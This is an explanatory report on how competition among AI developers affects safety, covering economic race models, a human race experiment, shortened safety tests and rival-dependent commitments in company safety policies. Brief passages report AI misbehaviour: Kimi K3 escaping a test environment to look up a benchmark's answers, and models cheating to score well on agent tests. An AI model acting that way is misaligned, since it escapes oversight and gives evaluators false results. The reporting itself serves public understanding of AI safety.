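In the joint model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. As the pool is split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off than if nobody built it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that lowers every firm's payoff by 12, and otherwise raises the winner's payoff by 10. Winning is worth −1 on average, but losing is worth −6, because the loser bears the same risk with no chance of the prize. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a disaster would affect the firm anyway, so it may as well take part and hope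 to win.

This may be why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development, and why they may sincerely want rules that bind everyone. It also complicates proposals to limit the computing power that developers can use. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are only a few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms can use them to do more safety work as well as to move faster.

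The two papers study different changes. Adding a player to Polborn's first model brings in another complete product but makes each player's advantage less decisive. In the joint model, more firms share the same resources. A new company that raises its own money and buys its own chips is more like the first case, and a company that breaks in two is more like the second.

### How much of the pressure comes from competition?

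In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tried to quantify the separate pressures that make developers hurry. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capabilities research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

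Slowing down usually lowers the risk because safety researchers have more time to learn before AI reaches each new level. Gan calls the amount by which another month of delay reduces the total hazard the "value of a month". A lab slows down until this value falls to a certain hurdle, which has three parts:

- **Impatience** adds 0.25% a month, the rate at which labs discount future profits.
- **Shared danger** adds 0.50%. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest.
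- **The contest** adds 7.5%. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

A racing lab therefore won't accept another month of delay unless it cuts the total hazard by about 8.3%. A rule that bound all the labs and served their joint interests would require a cut of only 0.25% for the same delay. The shared danger would no longer be a reason to hurry, because the rule would be based on all of it. Competition would also stop being a reason, since the labs can't all get ahead of one another.

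In the main scenario, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capabilities research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they spend 0.06%, take 69 months and have a 6% chance. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

Removing the contest alone would lower the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. But the figure depends on what we remove first. Making each lab count all the hazard it creates would lower the risk to 33% even with the contest in place, and removing the contest afterward would then account for only 39% of the total improvement. The two pressures multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them. Gan reports the average of the two orders, and repeats the exercise with a lower starting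 risk:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the improvement, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

These figures are weaker evidence about real companies than their precision suggests. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities research. Gan then chose the strength of the contest that would produce that behavior. The 7.5% is therefore what impatience and shared danger don't explain, not a measurement of how much companies want to win. Gan acknowledges this, and also that no contest, however strong, would produce the assumed behavior if the risk at full speed were below about 12%. Typical estimates in surveys of AI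 researchers are 5% to 10%, although those don't assume a full-speed race.

The comparison between racing and a common rule depends less on these choices. But the rule in the model serves the labs' interests. It leaves out the benefits the public would lose by waiting, such as earlier medical discoveries, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs. A government that counted both might choose a different speed.

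### Does safety work survive the race?

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so the labs in the model gain as much by hurrying as before and don't slow down. The accord could still lower the risk by making them do more safety work.

If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by raising their spending on capabilities research from 50% to 75%. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit,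 so safety work keeps most of its value. Combining 25% safety spending with a common rule would lower the risk to about 4%.

Gan also finds that publishing all capabilities research immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, because its discoveries would advance everyone. In practice, labs would withhold some findings or publish them late, and foreign rivals could also read whatever was published.

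The models disagree most about what one careful developer can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris's account of the joint paper, if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may follow a rival that slows down or race past it, depending on the equilibrium. In Gan's main scenario, if one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. When the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value, the others may speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

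Gan concludes that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's example, it brings only 27% of the improvement that a common rule would, but it still lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, which is a large benefit for one company to produce. The restrained lab gives the computing power it frees to its customers, so these figures leave out any safety research it could instead do with that power and share.

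## Do competitors cut safety in practice?

In an experiment simulating an AI race, people chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even when winning that way gave them about an even chance of losing everything. Real companies have shortened safety tests and weakened safety promises, but at least one also reduced its AI's dangerous ability in one area while trying to catch up. It is often hard to tell whether competition caused a change.

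### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. They took the experiment's example speeds from the 2019 model of when regulation helps or hinders a race, which Han co-wrote. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Their main analysis covers 338 people, with an average age of 28.5. About 44% were South African.

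In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more right away:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who played Unsafe half the time in the 60% group therefore had a 30% chance of a setback. Losers faced no such risk.

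These are the average earnings of players who never change their choice, along with how often the real players chose Unsafe from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Real players' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

A player who stays Safe against a rival that is always Unsafe earns only 5, so two players can get stuck playing Unsafe even though both would earn more by playing Safe. Always playing Safe is also easy to exploit. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, a player who plays Unsafe once and then Safe for the rest of the race beats an always-Safe rival by half a step. The player who does this has a 6.7% risk of a setback and earns about 103 on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe in every round.

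### How the players behaved

If players reliably switched to the choice with the highest payoff, nearly everyone would play Unsafe when the maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, and almost nobody would when it was 90%. Real players responded far less to the risk. At the 90% maximum, a winner who played Unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. That group played Unsafe more often than the others, but it was also 69% South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled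 for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

A player's choice was more closely related to the rival's last move. For example, a player who had just played Safe and was about level in the race might otherwise have had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe next. If the rival had just played Unsafe, that chance was about 65% in the main regression. It was only 57% in the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which used a separate baseline for each pair, and the effect just missed statistical significance. Some of the larger figure may therefore reflect pairs that were inclined to play Unsafe from the start.

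The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the idea behind the paper's title, is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. After both had played Unsafe, the player in front was instead slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

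They also built a model in which some players copy their rival's last move, and it roughly reproduces the results. But they chose the model's strategies after seeing how people had behaved, and the best-fitting version assumes that players often experiment and are only weakly drawn to strategies with higher payoffs. Copying is therefore a possible explanation for the behavior, but the model doesn't establish it.

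### From players to companies

In the experiment, ordinary people cut safety for £2, and their appetite for gambling didn't predict which of them would. This weakens the argument that only reckless people cut safety in a race. The experiment also gives some support to models in which developers match each other's behavior, so that a visible safety cut by one company can spread to others.

But a player in this game could see exactly how safe its rival had been, while AI companies mostly have to guess. Companies also have regulators, reputations and employees who may object. The biggest difference is that losing the race protects a player from the setback. At a 90% maximum, a player facing an Unsafe rival can earn about 17 by staying half a step behind and never winning, compared with 7 for matching the rival and tying. A company can't protect itself from a rival's AI catastrophe by coming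 second, so we can't use the game to predict how companies would respond to a danger they share.

Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased risk-taking compared with developing the technology alone. Company records have the same gap, because every frontier developer has competitors. The best available evidence on causes is the reasons insiders give for a change in safety practices, when the change happened, and whether companies under similar pressure made the same choice.

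### Shorter safety tests

OpenAI gave testers six months to examine GPT-4 before its release. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One of the models was o3, which was more capable than GPT-4.

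The lost time could matter a lot. TechBriefly (2025) relays the sources' claim that testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. Suppose testers are equally likely to find a problem on any day and take two months on average. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months, but only an 11% chance within a week. If automated tests let them do ten times as much each day, their chance of finding it within a week would rise to 69%. So a shorter test isn't necessarily worse, although the people the newspaper interviewed said that OpenAI's testing had also become less thorough.

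According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Their account is better evidence about the cause than the timing alone, because some of them had seen the testing from the inside. But they were anonymous, they may not have known why managers set the deadlines, and the many outlets that repeated the story all relied on one investigation.

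But OpenAI also slowed work on Astra after the Hugging Face break-in, even though its rivals were close. An alarming incident can evidently outweigh competitive pressure for a while. If developers published how long they planned to test each model and how long they actually tested it, outsiders could check whether testing gets shorter when a rival launches.

### Weaker promises and mixed grades

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, also helped fund Han's work on the race experiment. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approach certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.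 This is unusually direct evidence that competition affects safety policy, because the companies wrote that condition into the policies themselves. However, a company could also cite its rivals to justify a change it wanted anyway.

It is harder to say why companies changed their minds about military work. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed course and began seeking defense partners. They may have feared losing contracts to one another, but governments were also offering more of this work, and a company with no rivals might have accepted it too.

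The overall grades don't show a general collapse in safety practices:

| Company | Grade in 2024 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C |
| xAI | D+ or lower | F |

The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post about the first edition. The institute has since changed the set of companies it grades, and an expert panel's standards can shift as AI gets more dangerous, so small changes in the grades don't mean much. The latest grades are still low, and no company got above a C− for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

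The gaps between companies are more informative about competition than the averages are. In the latest edition of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The index includes no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, although xAI faces many of the same rivals as Anthropic. Competition may put careful companies at a disadvantage, but managers still have a good deal of choice about how careful to be.

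The three highest-graded companies are also the three in the lead, which fits the idea that developers cut safety when they fall behind. But leading companies have more money for safety research and may attract more of the people who want to do it. DeepSeek, for example, may have received its F because it had fewer resources, was trying to catch up, or had leaders who gave safety a low priority.

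We also can't infer from a company's grade how safely its models behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, now runs its own tests of models working as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score on 0.8% of trials. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's best models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attacks on them succeeded less than 3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. So a developer can do very well on one kind of safety and badly on another, and its position in the race doesn't explain either result by itself.

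### A pursuer that held something back

Moonshot made a sacrifice for safety with Kimi K3.1 Pro while it was behind the leaders. During development, it noticed that the model was getting better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had intended to teach the model this skill, and that Moonshot traced it to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, it removed the security material and tasks but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

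Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the material. Its in-house test gives a model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint, and asks it to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its choice. The following table combines the results with scores that ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists for two other hacking tests:

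| Model | Moonshot's test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | – | – |
| K3.1 Pro with the material left in | 90.5% | – | – |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 42.4 |

On this test, Moonshot gave up a lead over DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, so an attacker who wants a stronger hacking model can download DeepSeek's instead. The cut was also fairly small. The released model fails twice as many tasks as the uncut version but keeps about 83% of that version's improvement over Kimi K3.

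The commercial cost was probably small too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. K3.1 Pro also came first among open-weight models on a ranking based on how people's real tasks turned out. Customers who want programming help have little reason to mind that the model is worse at breaking into computers. Removing the material might still have made it slightly worse at legitimate security work, such as checking old code for flaws.

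Moonshot said it didn't want its open models to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability," and argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard depends on what competitors have released, so if closed models get better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous open model and still meet it.

Moonshot also had reasons besides conscience to cut its model's hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. NIST, the US standards agency, had also embarrassed the company by reporting from its tests that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, but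 that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

A week before the release, China's government proposed banning exports of AI tools that generate malware and restricting those that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The published proposal probably didn't prompt Moonshot's decision to curb the model's hacking ability, since a week is very little time to retrain such a large model, but Moonshot may have expected something like it.

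Other Chinese developers were becoming more careful. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. Z.ai reviewed the security risks of GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before releasing its weights in August, two months before the export proposal. Fear of regulation can't easily explain all of this. But if every company expects the same rules, each loses less by being careful, since its rivals will have to be careful too. Moonshot's decision is therefore good evidence that a company can give something up for safety while trying to catch up, but weaker evidence that it would give up a lot if its rivals were free to ignore the danger.

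### The limited release of Mythos

Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at hacking, out of general release and gave access only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Such an arrangement is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model.

Anthropic gave up the money it could have made by selling Mythos Preview to everyone. That sum is hard to estimate because many likely buyers could use its other Claude models instead. Anthropic also learned less than it would have by watching a much larger group of customers use the model. In return, it probably gained goodwill and closer relationships with the organizations that got access.

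Anthropic gave up much less of its position in the race, because a developer that limits a release can still use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one. Holding back Mythos Preview is therefore evidence that Anthropic would forgo some revenue for safety, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would let a rival get ahead. The six-week delay in training its next model is better evidence of that, though six weeks is fairly short.

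Some other limits on powerful models came from the US government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. It also asked OpenAI to show GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners while it assessed the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Because the government made similar demands of both companies, neither had to worry as much about losing customers to the other by being cautious.

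The benefit of a limited release lasts only until someone makes a similar model widely available. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes that K3.1 Pro scored within a few points of Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark, even after Moonshot's cuts. Moonshot published its weights in early November, so defenders can no longer assume that attackers lack a model of roughly that strength.

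## Should a developer's safety standards depend on what its rivals do?

When Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, it defended what remained by pointing to stronger closed models. It was using a *relative* standard, which allows a developer to release a system that adds little to the danger its rivals have already created. An *absolute* standard sets a fixed limit on the danger from a developer's own system, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's policy was mostly absolute until February 2026, when the company decided it could no longer promise to meet such a standard alone.

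### What each kind of standard allows

Relative standards make the most sense for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model is easiest to abuse. If people can already download a capable model with no safeguards, another developer won't prevent many attacks by spending an extra year on its own model's safeguards.

Relative safety standards make much less sense for loss of control, because each additional dangerous system adds another chance of disaster. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of their AI. All five meet a relative standard because none is worse than the rest, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. Each developer can also truthfully say that withdrawing its own system would lower that figure by only about four percentage points.

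The total would be about 5% if all five kept to an absolute limit of 1%, but 19% if only one did. Anthropic's complaint about its old policy was roughly that it had to carry the full burden of a strict standard while most of the risk depended on other companies.

How strict a relative standard is also depends on which rival a developer compares itself with. Matching the most careful rival can be demanding, but if developers match the least careful one, a single reckless company sets the standard for everybody.

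### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. If a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards. The original wording, which appears in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required a temporary pause in training more powerful models if the safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised more broadly that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

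Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

The policy did lead to better safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the next version, credits the old one with pushing the company to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic put the full ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025, but it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and its models were getting closer to those levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

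Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate, which made governments less likely to require the same safeguards of everyone.

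This reasoning is more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. A company that stops training for three months still has its existing models and can keep studying them. After two years, those models would be far behind and the company would probably have less money for research. The old policy set no time limit, and Anthropic doubted that it could meet some of the higher requirements without government help, so a pause could have lasted for years.

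But a lone slowdown wouldn't necessarily make things worse. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three labs still lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. Anthropic says only that a pause could make the world less safe, and that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ a lot for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer with such AI should have a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to argue that the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic's own plan is to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models'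 alignment and pursue ambitious security research. This work could help Anthropic make the recommended argument, but it doesn't promise to do so before it continues.

### Three promises that depend on rivals

The latest version of the policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Its Appendix A contains three *competitor-contingent commitments*, which are safety promises that apply only if rivals are behind or are taking comparable care. Two of them can require a delay.

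Anthropic promises that, if it is clearly in the lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies when it has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. Suppose the safety work needs eight months, the nearest rival is five months behind, and Anthropic counts anything over two months as a significant lead. It would have to wait three months, and could then go ahead with five months of safety work undone.

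Anthropic also promises to delay if its competitors are careful. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does. The promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors falls short. If there were four of them, and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it.

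The remaining promise, "general upleveling," is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if Anthropic can do so at a similar cost. It applies whether or not anyone has a highly capable model. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything while it catches up.

Neither promise to delay therefore applies in a close race with one careless developer, even though this is the situation that worries people most. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. Since both promises require clear or strong evidence about rivals, Anthropic will usually be free to continue when it is in doubt.

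Anthropic must justify continuing if it judges that the industry's AI poses a high risk but argues that its own systems add little to that risk. Its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain any benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must explicitly approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as a casual excuse, but they don't limit how much risk it may accept.

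In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even outside the three scenarios. The autumn delay to its next training run shows that it will sometimes slow down while rivals are close, but nobody can hold it to a promise only to consider pausing.

### Did the November announcement trigger them?

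On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier versions and with the policy. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The decision matters for Appendix A because version 3.4 uses this threshold to define a highly capable model.

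Either of two developments would meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. A dramatic acceleration means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold scaleup, the accelerated year's would be equivalent to an 81-fold scaleup. Anthropic may count an expected doubling of the pace as well as an observed one, provided the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

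Zinner recounts that METR used figures from the unredacted August Risk Report to calculate that progress was 1.97 times the baseline rate. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

It is unclear whether Anthropic now has a highly capable model. The policy uses that label for a model that crosses the threshold, but an acceleration happens across several models. In a document dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said it didn't think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Even if Anthropic doesn't have a highly capable model yet, the promise about being in the lead also covers one it will *imminently* develop. The company's decision rests largely on what it expects from future models, but the filing doesn't give a date for them.

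Even if such a model is imminent, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It is unlikely to have that evidence while OpenAI and Google are almost level with it.

The promise about careful competitors doesn't seem to apply either. Anthropic would have to show that every competitor close to having a highly capable model can already make the strong argument that the promise requires. This would be hard to show for OpenAI. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" that the company was still building towards.

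On the public evidence, neither promise to delay applies in December 2026, but the promise to match better safeguards does. Anthropic may know more about its rivals than it publishes. In its filing, it says only that it is evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and that further reports will follow.

The announcement is more likely to bring extra scrutiny. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must show the missing parts to at least one outside reviewer, which can then publish its disagreements. Scrutiny would be useful because Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge whether it was right about the threshold.

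### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be worked out in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

The promise makes sense if the rival's system is at least as likely to turn out well as OpenAI's own. OpenAI would gain nothing by rushing, and dropping out could give the rival more time for safety work. But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was careful enough and close enough to success, and a company that overrates its own safety relative to its rivals' might never do so. The promise also does not reduce the danger from a reckless rival.

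The promise may not mean as much as it once did. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but Euronews (2026) pointed out that the company's 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside. In those principles, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. A rival would need to know whether the promise to step aside has changed before relying on it.

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, deals with reckless rivals. Since April 2025, it has included a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause drew criticism at the time, Fortune (2025) reported. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI says it would:

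- rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

By severe harm, OpenAI means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

If every developer adopted this clause and obeyed it, none could loosen its standards first. The danger is that a developer that hasn't adopted it releases a system, which could allow all the others to lower their standards partway toward that developer's. The limit on overall risk also works better for misuse than for loss of control. A rival's unguarded model may reduce the number of attacks OpenAI's safeguards can prevent, but it doesn't make OpenAI's system any less likely to escape.

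The clause may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest danger levels. The April 2025 version still applied in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards and did not use its rivals as a reason to weaken them.

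Google DeepMind's condition is broader and vaguer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google has since revised, warned that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Google reasoned that some protections do society much less good unless every developer with dangerous models uses them. This is true of protections against misuse, but Google didn't limit the condition to those.

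The promises with clearer triggers differ in what happens when a developer doesn't know enough about its rivals:

| Promise | When it applies | What changes | If the developer can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic delays until it can argue that risk is contained, or loses its lead | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | Every relevant competitor can argue that risk is contained | Anthropic delays until its protection is as good as theirs | No duty to delay |
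| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its requirements | Requirements stay the same |
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful project is close to building AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and helps | OpenAI keeps competing |

The last column matters because developers often don't know how careful their rivals are. OpenAI said in an essay, summarized in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must keep its stricter rule until it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Anthropic's stricter rule applies only once it has confirmed that its rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI's approach to missing evidence is therefore safer, though its policy isn't necessarily stricter overall,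 because the two companies start from different requirements.

### Is it better to promise less?

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for Anthropic's policy change, argues that rigid promises distort safety work and that the rest of the world might ignore one company's slowdown. He also thinks a voluntary practice can influence regulation without being an ironclad commitment, because governments find it easier to require what companies already do.

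Anthropic's history gives some support to the point about distortion. Its original policy required a full round of testing every three months. Anthropic found that this made teams test often instead of thoroughly, and extended the interval to six months in October 2024. It had finished its latest round three days late, and reported that the extra time produced better tests.

A promise to pause at a threshold also gives a company a reason to decide that it hasn't reached it, or to make the required safeguards easier to meet. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers at that level didn't warrant the extra protection, and it may be right. Still, a company that writes its own absolute standard can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

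This is an argument for letting someone else set or check the standard. Conditional promises have the same weakness, since Anthropic also judges whether its rivals are careful and whether its lead is significant. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new Risk Reports and safety roadmap still rely largely on self-reporting. Checking on a competitor is even harder, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic observed in comments Quartz reported in June.

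Williams and Freund still think, on balance, that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave commitments in place that it won't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. But he argues that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions, and that withdrawing them made future trust harder between companies and with governments.

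That loss of trust can do harm if companies will slow down only when they expect others to do the same. Suppose a company values both companies slowing down at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 1. It should slow down only if it thinks the chance of its rival joining it is more than two-thirds. If a withdrawn promise lowers its estimate of that chance from 75% to 60%, it will race, even though it would prefer that both slowed down.

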